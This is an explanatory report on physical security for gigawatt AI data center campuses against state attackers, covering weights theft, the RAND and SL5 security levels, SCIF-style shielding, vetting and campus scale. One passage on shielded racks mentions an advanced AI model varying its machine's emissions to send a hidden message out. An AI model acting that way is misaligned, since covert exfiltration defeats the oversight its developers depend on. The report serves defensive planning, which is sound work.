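# Protecting gigawatt AI campuses against state attackers: physical security, cost and feasibility

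## What is being protected, and from whom?

A gigawatt AI campus is a site of one or more data center buildings whose computing equipment can draw about one gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. AI companies use these sites to train their models and run them for customers. They do this on accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic of AI. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of these chips. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich consider the sites tempting targets for states such as China and Russia.

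Physical security means the guards, fences, locks, walls and access rules that keep people and their instruments away from the machines. Most proposals for protecting AI sites start with one asset, the model weights.

### Model weights

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. During training, software repeatedly adjusts them using a huge body of data until the model performs well. Running the model means doing arithmetic with them. They are the product of everything the developer spent on data, research and computing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which shaped most later work on the subject, put training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both early models by today's standards.

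A copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original. Besides the weights, according to RAND, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The developer also loses control over how the model is used. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that a developer is less able to monitor misuse when others hold the weights than when people can reach the model only through the developer's own service. A thief can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights. The owner may not notice the theft, because nothing goes missing, and nobody can recall a copy. RAND counted one case,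 arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Weights are nonetheless easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so large. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Nobody can memorize that much data, and sending it out through a network takes time and may attract attention. One defense is therefore to cap the amount of data that can leave the building. *Securing AI Model Weights* discusses such limits, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no attacker can have stolen more than that, whatever the method. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a two-terabyte file would take 200 days. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that compression could cut the time needed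 for a theft from months to days.

A large file is harder to steal over a network or memorize, but its size protects it much less from someone inside the building, because two terabytes fit on a drive about the size of a stick of chewing gum. This is one reason a digital asset needs guards.

A training method has no such bulk. Thiergart describes the most valuable ones as sometimes "just a couple lines of code". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on protecting methods, uses the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies most current language models. Experts at a workshop for the report thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Many people also need to know the methods to do their work, while few need to read the raw weights, since most tasks can go through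 an interface that doesn't release the file.

### Where the weights sit

Long-term copies of the model are on storage servers, where encryption can protect them as long as the keys stay secret. Training creates more copies. A run lasts weeks or months on hardware that regularly fails, so the software saves the model's state at intervals, in copies called checkpoints, and can restart from the last one. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished model, and one run can leave many behind.

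The hardest copies of the weights to protect are those in use, which accelerators must hold in their own memory while a model trains or runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, calls for tamper protection for this memory because the data in it are unencrypted during computation. The memory is also spread across too many accelerators to fit in a single vault. A two-terabyte model fills about ten accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each, so a cluster of hundreds of thousands serving one model could hold its weights thousands of times over.

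The weights are also kept in more than one kind of place. RAND distinguished five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service, and machines run by outside organizations. An attacker can steal the weights from one poorly guarded copy in any of these environments, even if the others are secure. In May 2025, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

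### The attacker

How much protection a campus needs depends on who might attack it. The field now uses a scale developed by Sella Nevo and four colleagues at RAND, with Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, after they interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Each class has a matching Security Level (SL1 to SL5), which is the security a system needs to withstand attacks of that class.

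| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
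| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and state resources | A year | $10 million | Leading states' standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states' top priorities | SL5 |

The leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the few operations they care about most, and Thiergart and colleagues use it as the adversary for their standard. The budgets probably understate what a state can do because, as RAND points out, a state reuses tools and infrastructure it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it far less than it would cost an outsider starting from scratch.

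The definitions are also more cautious at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore offers the levels as "a rough tool for calibrating" measures against results and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so meeting SL5 does not certify that a system is safe.

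Physical attack is only part of what these states can do. RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, seven of which involve unauthorized physical access, from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. The others include exploiting software flaws, using stolen credentials, tampering with supplies and bribing staff, and spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

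Hackers tied to China are suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Both agencies have the kind of physical protection that the strictest AI proposals would copy. AI companies have started recruiting from US intelligence to counter foreign spies (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

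OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be well short of the upper levels. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of December 4 that places both at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But the company's August risk report had put state attackers with novel exploits outside the scope of its current safeguards.

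### What a state may want from the site

RAND's 2024 scale addresses only theft of the weights, which gives the thief a working model at once. The attacker has good reason to stay unnoticed, and will target the machines that hold the weights or the encryption keys that unlock stored copies. Unlike the weights, the keys are not protected by their size, because a common type is only 32 bytes long.

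A state may prefer the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains, whereas stolen weights are one model that will age. It is worth little, however, to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to use it. The campus may also be the wrong place to look, since methods live in code, documents and conversations, and the researchers mostly work somewhere else. (Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get them all to move to the desert.)

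A developer can even take some of another model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the other's answers. Physical security can't prevent this, because the developer doesn't need to approach any site. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from US models for distillation, through ordinary customer channels and resellers.

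Sabotage of a training run is a different kind of operation, because nothing has to leave the building. Thiergart worries about covert damage that is very hard to detect and has only a gradual effect at first, so the developer wastes computing time on a model that underperforms. She expects the incentive for sabotage to rise once rivals are nearly level and AI systems do much of the research, because a delay of weeks or months might then decide who leads. A saboteur can tamper with the training data or the software, and may also be able to use equipment that never handles model weights. The IAPS study warns of tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation.

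Finally, a state may want to destroy the computing capacity. It can do this without access to a computer, because a data center stops when it loses power or cooling, and an attacker who wants destruction has less need for secrecy. Thiergart and colleagues include availability among the things SL5 should protect, but the physical requirements in their draft deal mostly with keeping out intruders and preventing information leaks.

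### Protection borrowed from intelligence work

Those requirements come from SCIFs (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities), the rooms that the US government accredits for handling its most sensitive intelligence. A SCIF's walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, and it has alarms, controlled entry and enough soundproofing to stop people outside from listening in.

The US intelligence directive ICD 705 and its technical specifications govern how agencies and contractors build and run SCIFs. Thiergart and colleagues adapt ICD 705 for AI companies. An important change is that a company's own security chief or site security manager, rather than the government, would accredit the space.

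TEMPEST is the study and prevention of information leaks through the electromagnetic and other emissions of equipment. Chips give off faint electromagnetic signals and draw varying amounts of power as they compute, and an attacker who measures these signals can sometimes recover a secret such as an encryption key. The usual defenses are to shield the room with metal and condition its power supply.

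According to Thiergart and colleagues, which parts of ICD 705 apply to a campus depends on whether the priority is only to prevent theft of weights and keys, or also to prevent sabotage, theft of methods and threats from the AI models themselves. If the concern is theft of weights, the strictest zone could in principle shrink to the rooms where weights and keys are present, though on a campus full of accelerators those rooms may be most of the floor space. To prevent sabotage, the defender must also consider the power and cooling plant and everyone who services it. To protect methods, the boundary must also include the researchers' offices, wherever those are. A shielded room is almost irrelevant to preventing destruction, which requires the defender to think about the outer fence, the substation and the lines that feed it.

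The intelligence agencies developed these rules for spaces that are far smaller than an AI campus and hold far fewer machines. Can a company apply the same protection at gigawatt scale, how much of the site could it protect, and what would that cost?

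## What do the highest security levels require at the site?

Two documents detail what a company would have to build and do at the site. RAND lists measures for each Security Level in an appendix to its 2024 study, and Thiergart and colleagues turn SL5 into a draft standard for buildings and staff. RAND's list is mostly about guarding, searching and supervising, while the draft standard has much more on construction. Neither gives figures for a site of a particular size, so a company planning a gigawatt campus has to work out for itself how many guards, inspectors and shielded walls the measures would require.

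### Guards, searches and supervision

RAND's security levels are cumulative, so an SL5 site must also meet the requirements for SL1 to SL4. At SL2, the data center must have guards, admit only authorized people and log visitors. An ordinary cloud provider's data center is guarded well enough for SL2.

At SL3, every route from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints at all hours. Guards sweep the premises for intruders frequently (RAND's example is hourly), and staff search meticulously for unauthorized devices less often, such as monthly. The device search matters because a small recorder or transmitter can keep working long after the person who planted it has left. The company runs this security itself or hires a high-end firm, rather than relying on the building's owner, and has testers try to break in.

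Because the leading states that SL4 is meant to stop can recruit insiders, guards and electronic systems cover every route to what RAND calls the protected setup, and neither one person nor two together can reach it without further approval. The company records each entry in both a paper logbook and the electronic system, and nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick inside or nearby. Technicians take the cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules out of the machines, and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy.

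At SL4, RAND asks for only simple protection against leaking emissions. Machines that hold weights should not share a room with untrusted equipment, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall next to an untrusted space. Even these rules exclude any cloud service that can't give the developer a separate room.

The company decides how much the protected setup includes, from a single device to a whole data center. On a campus, that choice determines how many doors need guards.

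SL5 adds these physical measures:

- Multiple armed guards, together with electronic systems, secure the protected areas at all times.
- Nobody, however senior, may interact with the system without other trusted, authorized people present.
- Staff inspect every device on the isolated network for drill holes, bugs, swapped cables and unauthorized equipment. RAND's example of a suitable interval is a week.
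- Technicians physically remove or disable the communication parts in those devices, where a software setting might have been enough before.
- Any system that contains the weights or can reach them gets protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI, the US government's top-secret "sensitive compartmented information".

RAND does not specify how many armed guards a site needs or discuss their weapons, training or command. The inspection rule, which covers every device on the isolated network, is more specific and probably harder to meet. RAND expects that network to include the training cluster, so at a campus built mainly for training, the rule could cover most of the machines on the site.

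The company also has to follow these rules even when they hurt its business. In RAND's example, engineers could debug a critical fault in the live service by connecting an outside device to the isolated network, but SL5 forbids this even if the service stays down. Some of the protection also extends beyond the site. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support to make them harder to threaten or extort.

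### Red Zones and Black Zones

Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into zones according to its computer networks. Every system with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, which is a physically hardened area. Protected information means the models the company has designated for SL5 protection, and related secrets. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information. Red and Black Zones can be in the same building.

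The Red Zone is therefore larger than the area where the weights are. A terminal that lets a researcher run experiments on the protected network belongs in a Red Zone even if it is in an office in San Francisco. The protected network contains a more isolated part, the Weight Enclave, for machines that access the weights directly to train, run, fine-tune or examine the model.

By this definition, a pump house or substation could be a Black Zone if its control systems have no path to the protected network. But power, cooling and fire suppression systems often serve several halls, and Thiergart and colleagues list isolating these shared systems between Red Zones as an open question. This matters a great deal at a gigawatt site, where power and cooling equipment takes up much of the land and needs its own maintenance crews.

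Outside the hardened Red Zones, the company adds fences, controls on entry to buildings and further controlled areas. These are meant to raise the chance of detecting an intruder before he reaches a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to consider these measures when they choose a site and lay out its buildings.

### The building

Like a SCIF, a Red Zone is a closed shell. It has no windows unless a safety code requires one, and any window it does have can't open and is shielded against radio and optical leaks. Every duct, pipe and cable that crosses the shell has to leave it intact. An office SCIF has a few openings for these, but a data hall has many more and larger ones because it takes in megawatts of power and has to remove nearly all of it as heat.

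Thiergart and colleagues also ask for soundproofing to Sound Group 3 or 4, as defined in the SCIF rules. This makes sense in a room where people discuss secrets, but it seems like a good requirement to relax in a hall full of fans and pumps, at least if the company's priority is to prevent theft of the weights.

A Red Zone also needs the usual TEMPEST defenses, radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning. All equipment is wired. No one may bring in wireless devices, microphones, videoconferencing equipment or meeting cameras.

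The draft concentrates on measures like these because they take years to plan. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) states the goal of making SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, in a form that a company could activate within six months of deciding to. A company may be able to hire some guards in six months, but it could not realistically install metal shielding under a floor that already holds rows of running racks.

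Inside the shielded building, machines in a Weight Enclave that process protected models also need shielded racks. The racks must reduce signals from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which lets out only one ten-billionth of their power. They provide a second layer of protection if the building's shielding fails, and they separate one part of the enclave from another. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend them because an advanced AI model might vary its own machine's emissions to send out a hidden message.

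They have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. A rack rated at 60 decibels would let out 10,000 times as much power as one rated at 100, though still only a millionth of the original signal. The 60-decibel rack may be enough if the building's own shielding works.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires all traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the Red Zone, encrypted or not, to run through a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms that detect tampering. This is stricter than the intelligence rules the draft borrows from, which require such conduit for an ordinary SCIF only when traffic is unencrypted. A company whose buildings exchange data from an enclave would need the conduit along every route that carries this data between them.

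### Alarms and the response to them

Sensors cover every entry point in the Red Zone's perimeter, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Motion detectors work better in a room that is locked and empty at night than in a hall where technicians come and go at all hours.

The site must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if it uses closed storage, where secret material is in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty. The limit is 5 minutes for open storage, where the material is accessible outside such containers. Thiergart and colleagues do not say which limit applies to a data hall. The 5-minute limit seems right, because the weights are in the memory of running machines, which cannot be locked in containers when staff leave.

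A guard walking briskly covers about 500 meters in five minutes, and less if there are locked doors on the way. A campus much wider than that would need several guard posts or a patrol in vehicles. The draft doesn't specify how many guards must respond or whether they carry weapons. It does state that SL5 needs many controls beyond those in this first version, so the omission doesn't mean that it rejects RAND's armed guards.

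### Who may go in

People enter and leave a Red Zone through mantraps, which are vestibules with two interlocking doors. Each has multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person following the first.

What a person may do on the other side depends on vetting. Thiergart and colleagues sort every job in the company into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and his or her references. The obligations grow with the level as well:

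- SenL-3 staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- SenL-4 staff also give notice of travel.
- SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort. The level was designed for the few people who look after the weights, but even an electrician needs it to walk through the hall alone. Everyone else, including vendors' technicians and SenL-4 employees, needs a SenL-5 escort at all times, and everything they do is logged.

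Two authorized people must also be present at all times. If visiting technicians don't count as authorized, even one would need two SenL-5 holders in the room. The draft doesn't limit how many visitors one escort may watch, and any such limit will largely determine how many escorts a busy site needs.

The SL5 Task Force has since changed its approach to vetting. Its *Personnel Screening*, a later web text of the same rule, requires people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves to be vetted "in proportion to that access". The company can arrange this through a formal partnership with the government or through the private SenL scheme. The partnership would give the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. The task force calls vetting at the highest tiers "an active area of research". If it also rewrites the entry rule to focus on the enclave, fewer people will need the top level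 of vetting. Two separate problems are whether private vetting can be good enough and whether anyone could vet a campus workforce in time.

RAND is stricter than the draft on one point, how often employees are screened. From SL3 upward, its list includes extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Thiergart and colleagues would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. At SL4, RAND adds a program like the one the US military uses to judge the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons.

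### Differences and gaps

Neither RAND nor the task force requires government accreditation. RAND calls it unnecessary but advises companies to consult the relevant agencies for the full specifications. Thiergart and colleagues let the company accredit itself, but ask in an appendix whether such self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance". There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a security chief who refuses to approve a hall may be holding up billions of dollars of his own employer's equipment.

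Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since proposed a much larger role for the government. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* finds that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI while defending it against the top operations of the most capable states. Nevo wants a feasibility study first, then small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and only then full-scale sites. The government, rather than the companies, would own these sites and operate them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Companies would then rarely need to certify their own security.

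The documents also differ over how much of ICD 705, the SCIF rulebook, should apply. RAND wants protection equivalent to a SCIF's for every system that contains the weights or has access to them. Thiergart and colleagues ask only for the parts of ICD 705 that fit the company's priorities, and they suggest that SL5 may need an updated version with additions for AI data centers. They summarize the main requirements but don't list which ones a company may drop for each threat, so two companies could follow the draft and build quite different halls.

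The class of emission protection is also unsettled. In TEMPEST practice, it depends largely on how close an eavesdropper could place a receiver. A big campus can keep eavesdroppers farther away, and the power of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. A receiver 100 meters away instead of 10 picks up a hundredth of the power, a drop of 20 decibels, even without shielding. A company could therefore argue for a less demanding class. But distance doesn't protect against a receiver that a bribed contractor has left inside the fence, and a construction site with thousands of workers offers many chances to leave one.

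Data center security standards rarely recommend sufficient emission controls except in classified settings, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation's survey of widely used security standards.

Inspection requirements also differ. RAND wants staff to look over every device on the isolated network about once a week. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues asks for inspection of critical components before first use and "periodically thereafter", at an interval the company chooses, with methods such as X-rays, analysis of materials and electrical tests. For the security features of accelerators, it accepts tests on a sample of the chips before delivery is final. A weekly look can find a cable that someone swapped in the past few days, whereas X-rays may find a component that someone altered before it reached the site. A campus facing the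 most capable states would want both, but X-raying everything weekly is infeasible.

The SL5 Task Force still hasn't decided whether the Weight Enclave should have its own racks in a shared room, its own room or its own building. This is the biggest gap for anyone planning a building. The Task Force's *Open Questions*, from the web version of the standard, also lists the emission class, the rating of the racks, the shared utilities and self-certification as undecided. An architect would need answers to most of these questions before drawing the floor plan.

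### What NIST leaves out

The US government has not supplied the answers either. The White House's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and in July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of an analysis meant to prepare for them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), Special Publication 800-239, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the buildings, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel to a separate initiative.

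Guo and Tomlinson also divide a data center into computing, data storage, access and management zones, but these group machines by function rather than physical location. Servers in different zones may stand side by side, so the zones don't show which rooms need guards or shielding.

The NIST draft is more useful on attacks that physical protection won't stop. Servers contain small management processors that let administrators control the machines remotely, and an attacker who takes one over can get beneath the operating system and its defenses. Guo and Tomlinson also discuss confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data isolated and encrypted while in use. This could protect data even from the data center's own operators. They also mention limiting how fast data can enter and leave some high-security sites.

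Version 0.1 of a voluntary standard states that established standards, guidelines and best practices for AI data center security are lacking. The public comment period on the draft ended on September 25, 2026. For now, a company that wants to secure a campus against state attackers has this draft and RAND's list. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that operators must either treat AI sites like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls.

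### How the requirements grow

Every requirement takes more work on a larger site, but the work doesn't always scale with the same quantity. The area of a building's shell grows almost in proportion to its floor area. A hall 100 meters square and 10 meters high has 20,000 square meters of floor and ceiling and only 4,000 of wall. Quadrupling the floor area at the same height makes the shell about 3.7 times as large, so a company saves little on shielding by building bigger halls.

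The need for racks and inspections grows with the number of machines, whatever the size of the hall. Denser racks would reduce the floor area to shield but not the number of chips to check. The need for vetting, escorts and vestibules grows with the number of people who have to enter and how often. More machines also mean more repairs, which require more people to enter.

The table lists the main driver of each requirement, based on the wording of the rules, because neither RAND nor the task force provides such a breakdown.

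| Requirement | Asked for by | Floor area | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route | RAND, SL3 | Yes | | |
| Frequent sweeps for intruders, such as hourly | RAND, SL3 | Yes | | |
| Routine searches for planted devices, such as monthly | RAND, SL3 | Yes | Yes | |
| Guards and electronic systems on every route, with armed guards at SL5 | RAND, SL4 and SL5 | Yes | | |
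| Approval and double logging of entries | RAND, SL4 | | | Yes |
| Frequent inspection of every isolated device, such as weekly | RAND, SL5 | | Yes | |
| Physical removal or disabling of wireless parts | RAND, SL5; Thiergart and colleagues | | Yes | |
| No one alone with the machines | RAND, SL5; Thiergart and colleagues | | | Yes |
| Continuous, windowless, soundproofed shell | Thiergart and colleagues | Yes | | |
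| Radio shielding of the Red Zone | Thiergart and colleagues | Yes | | |
| Dedicated power conditioning | Thiergart and colleagues | | Yes | |
| Shielded racks in Weight Enclaves | Thiergart and colleagues | | Yes | |
| Alarmed conduit for enclave traffic leaving the Red Zone | Thiergart and colleagues | Yes | Yes | |
| Intrusion sensors and alarm response in 5 or 15 minutes | Thiergart and colleagues | Yes | | |
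| Entry vestibules | Thiergart and colleagues | | | Yes |
| SenL-5 vetting, with rescreening every 13 months | Thiergart and colleagues | | | Yes |
| Continuous escort for everyone else | Thiergart and colleagues | | | Yes |

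## How large is the site that would have to be protected?

The burden of guards, shielding and inspections depends on the floor area and the number of machines and people they have to cover. Operators publish only some of these figures, and much of the rest comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. At the end of November 2026, it ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first at 1,246 megawatts, followed by Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts and Stargate Abilene in Texas at 824 megawatts.

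These figures are approximate and cover only IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Three campuses in late 2026

Stargate Abilene has some of the best public records. Its eight buildings stand on 1,100 acres and have up to about 4 million square feet of floor space, according to Oracle (2025), which owns the chips there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each building at 103 megawatts and estimates that the last two began running around the start of November, though Oracle had given no date for them. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for one of those two lists a single-story data hall of about 480,000 square feet, a fire pump building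 and a 300-square-foot guard house.

In March 2025 the developer of the Abilene site, Crusoe, had about 2,000 people there each day and expected nearly 5,000 (Crusoe 2025), but Oracle counted more than 6,400 that September. In w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, Crusoe thanks 7,000 workers who came every day. One electrical contractor had about 1,800 workers at its peak, Construction Digest reports. The first building was already running in late September 2025, so thousands of construction workers were on the same campus as live AI machines.

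Far fewer people will work there permanently, though forecasts differ. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development body, expected at least 50 jobs per building, or at least 400 in all. Oracle expects nearly 1,700 on-site jobs, including those at a nearby expansion. That expansion is probably the 672-megawatt project that, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, began as an extension of Stargate and ended up with Microsoft. If so, two competing companies will have data halls on neighboring land.

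Colossus 2 is much more compact. Baxtel's *xAI*, an entry in a data center directory, describes the original purchase as 100 acres and a million-square-foot property with an existing warehouse. The site is small partly because its gas turbines are across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI, so competing developers may have model weights in the same complex.

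Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana was not yet running any AI chips in late November 2026, but it is planned to be much larger. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of IT power in nearly 10 million square feet, with 7,500 construction jobs at the peak and about 1,000 permanent jobs. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Fortune (2026) found that Meta began with 2,250 acres and then quietly bought roughly 1,400 more next door.

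### The reference campus

These sites differ too much for any one of them to serve as a standard, so calculations about guards and costs need a worked example. The reference campus has one gigawatt of IT power. Suppose it uses racks like Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet that holds 72 accelerators and draws about 142 kilowatts:

- 1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 142 kilowatts per rack ≈ 7,000 racks
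- 7,000 racks × 72 accelerators ≈ 500,000 accelerators

The figures from Colossus 2 are close to this. SpaceX's stock market filing, which Epoch AI quotes, gives 220 megawatts for a cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors. That is 2 kilowatts per processor, or 144 kilowatts for 72.

However, the division leaves no power for the network switches between racks, the storage servers and other equipment. Epoch AI estimates that all the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws about 14% more power than the GPU servers alone. With the same allowance, a gigawatt would power about 6,200 accelerator racks, or 440,000 accelerators. Abilene falls between the two figures, with about 50,000 chips in each 103-megawatt building, or 485,000 per gigawatt. (Crusoe announced 50,000 "NVL72s" per building, but that many racks would draw about seven gigawatts, so it must have meant chips.) Half a million accelerators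 per gigawatt is therefore a reasonable round number, though slightly high.

The number of racks depends heavily on their design. An older air-cooled rack with four servers of eight H100 chips each draws about 40 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power 25,000 of them, with 800,000 accelerators in total. Nvidia has also announced a design that draws about 600 kilowatts, and a gigawatt would power fewer than 1,700 of those. A per-rack requirement such as shielding could therefore apply to 15 times as many racks at one campus as at another with the same power.

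Floor area varies less. Abilene has just under 5 million square feet per gigawatt. The two Microsoft buildings next door have about 738,000 square feet each, according to Baxtel's *Crusoe*, or 2.2 million per gigawatt. Meta's plan for Hyperion comes to 2 million per gigawatt. Racks cover very little of this floor. A building at Abilene has about 700 racks, each covering about 8 square feet, and nearly 700 square feet of floor per rack. The rest is aisles, electrical rooms, corridors, offices and other support space. A builder who had to shield the floor would have a strong reason to pack the racks closer together.

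The number of buildings depends on how much power each one uses. A gigawatt campus would need ten buildings like Abilene's, but only three like the first building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus, which Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts at 369 megawatts.

If the sites were square, the shape that needs the least fence of any rectangle of the same area, the 100 acres at Colossus 2 would need 2.5 kilometers of fence and the 1,100 acres at Abilene would need 8.4. Fairwater is between them at 315 acres, according to Tom's Hardware's report of the original announcement. A square 500-acre site is about 1.4 kilometers across, so a guard on foot could not cross it within the SL5 draft's five-minute alarm limit.

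Entrances are harder to estimate from public records. A campus probably needs two to four vehicle gates, to separate staff from deliveries and construction traffic. If each building has one staff entrance and one or two loading docks, three to ten buildings would have 6 to 30 doors in regular use. Emergency exits add many more. US fire codes generally limit the walk to an exit to 250 or 300 feet in buildings of this kind with sprinklers, so a hall as big as Abilene's probably needs at least ten exits. People inside must always be able to open these doors, so the company can put alarms on them but can't lock staff in.

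Forecasts of permanent jobs range from 200 per gigawatt at Hyperion to about 1,100 per gigawatt at Abilene. The Abilene number uses Oracle's figure and includes the Microsoft site. These forecasts come from companies and development agencies that want to advertise jobs, and they may not include visiting technicians. Construction crews don't grow in proportion to power, because a bigger project can keep the same crews for more years. Hyperion's plan is six times as large as Abilene's, but its forecast peak construction workforce is only slightly larger.

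| Feature | Reference campus | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1 gigawatt | Fixed |
| Accelerator racks | 7,000 | 1,700 to 25,000, depending on design |
| Accelerators | 500,000 | 440,000 to 500,000 with current racks, 800,000 with older ones |
| Buildings | 6 | 3 to 10 |
| Floor area | 3 million square feet (280,000 square meters) | 2 to 5 million square feet |
| Land | 500 acres | 100 to 1,100 acres |
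| Perimeter | 6 kilometers | 2.5 to 8.5 kilometers |
| Vehicle gates | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Building doors in regular use | 15 | 6 to 30 |
| Construction workers at the peak | 7,000 | 5,000 to 7,500 |
| Permanent staff | 500 | 200 to 1,100 |

The values for land, floor area and buildings are round numbers within the ranges, not averages. The figures for gates and doors are assumptions.

### Outside the computing halls

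Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50% to a site's IT power, so the reference campus would need 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts. Abilene has two substations, one for 200 megawatts and one for a gigawatt, and ten gas turbines beside its second building. Crusoe says the site's power plan also includes large batteries and solar power.

The cooling plant carries the halls' heat outside. At Abilene, liquid circulates past the chips in a closed loop, and satellite images show rows of chillers. Colossus 2 also has arrays of large outdoor fans. Much of the equipment connecting these systems is out of sight. Fairwater has 120 miles of underground medium-voltage cable and 72.6 miles of mechanical piping, according to Microsoft figures quoted by Tom's Hardware.

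Some of the equipment that keeps a campus running is outside the campus. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the generating capacity for Colossus 2 at about 1.3 gigawatts, including the turbines in Mississippi. Hyperion will depend on gas plants owned by the utility Entergy Louisiana, two next to the campus and another nearby. Fiber-optic cables also run for long distances beyond the property, along roads and other public routes. A company can't post guards along all these cables or inside a utility's power plant without the owners' agreement.

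Utility crews maintain the substations and transmission lines, telecom companies repair the fiber, and turbine and chiller manufacturers often send their own technicians. Truck drivers deliver racks, spare parts and fuel to the loading docks. A company that installed 7,000 racks over a year would receive about 19 a day, each with 72 accelerators and thousands of other parts that someone could have altered in transit.

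The main companies at a site can have separate roles. At Abilene, Lancium handles the land and the grid connection, Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. ENR, a construction trade magazine, names DPR Construction as the lead builder, with Rosendin Electric and Southland Brandt as prime contractors. OpenAI has the most to lose if someone steals its weights, but it would have to get any rule about who may enter the site written into several other companies' contracts.

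### What operators already do

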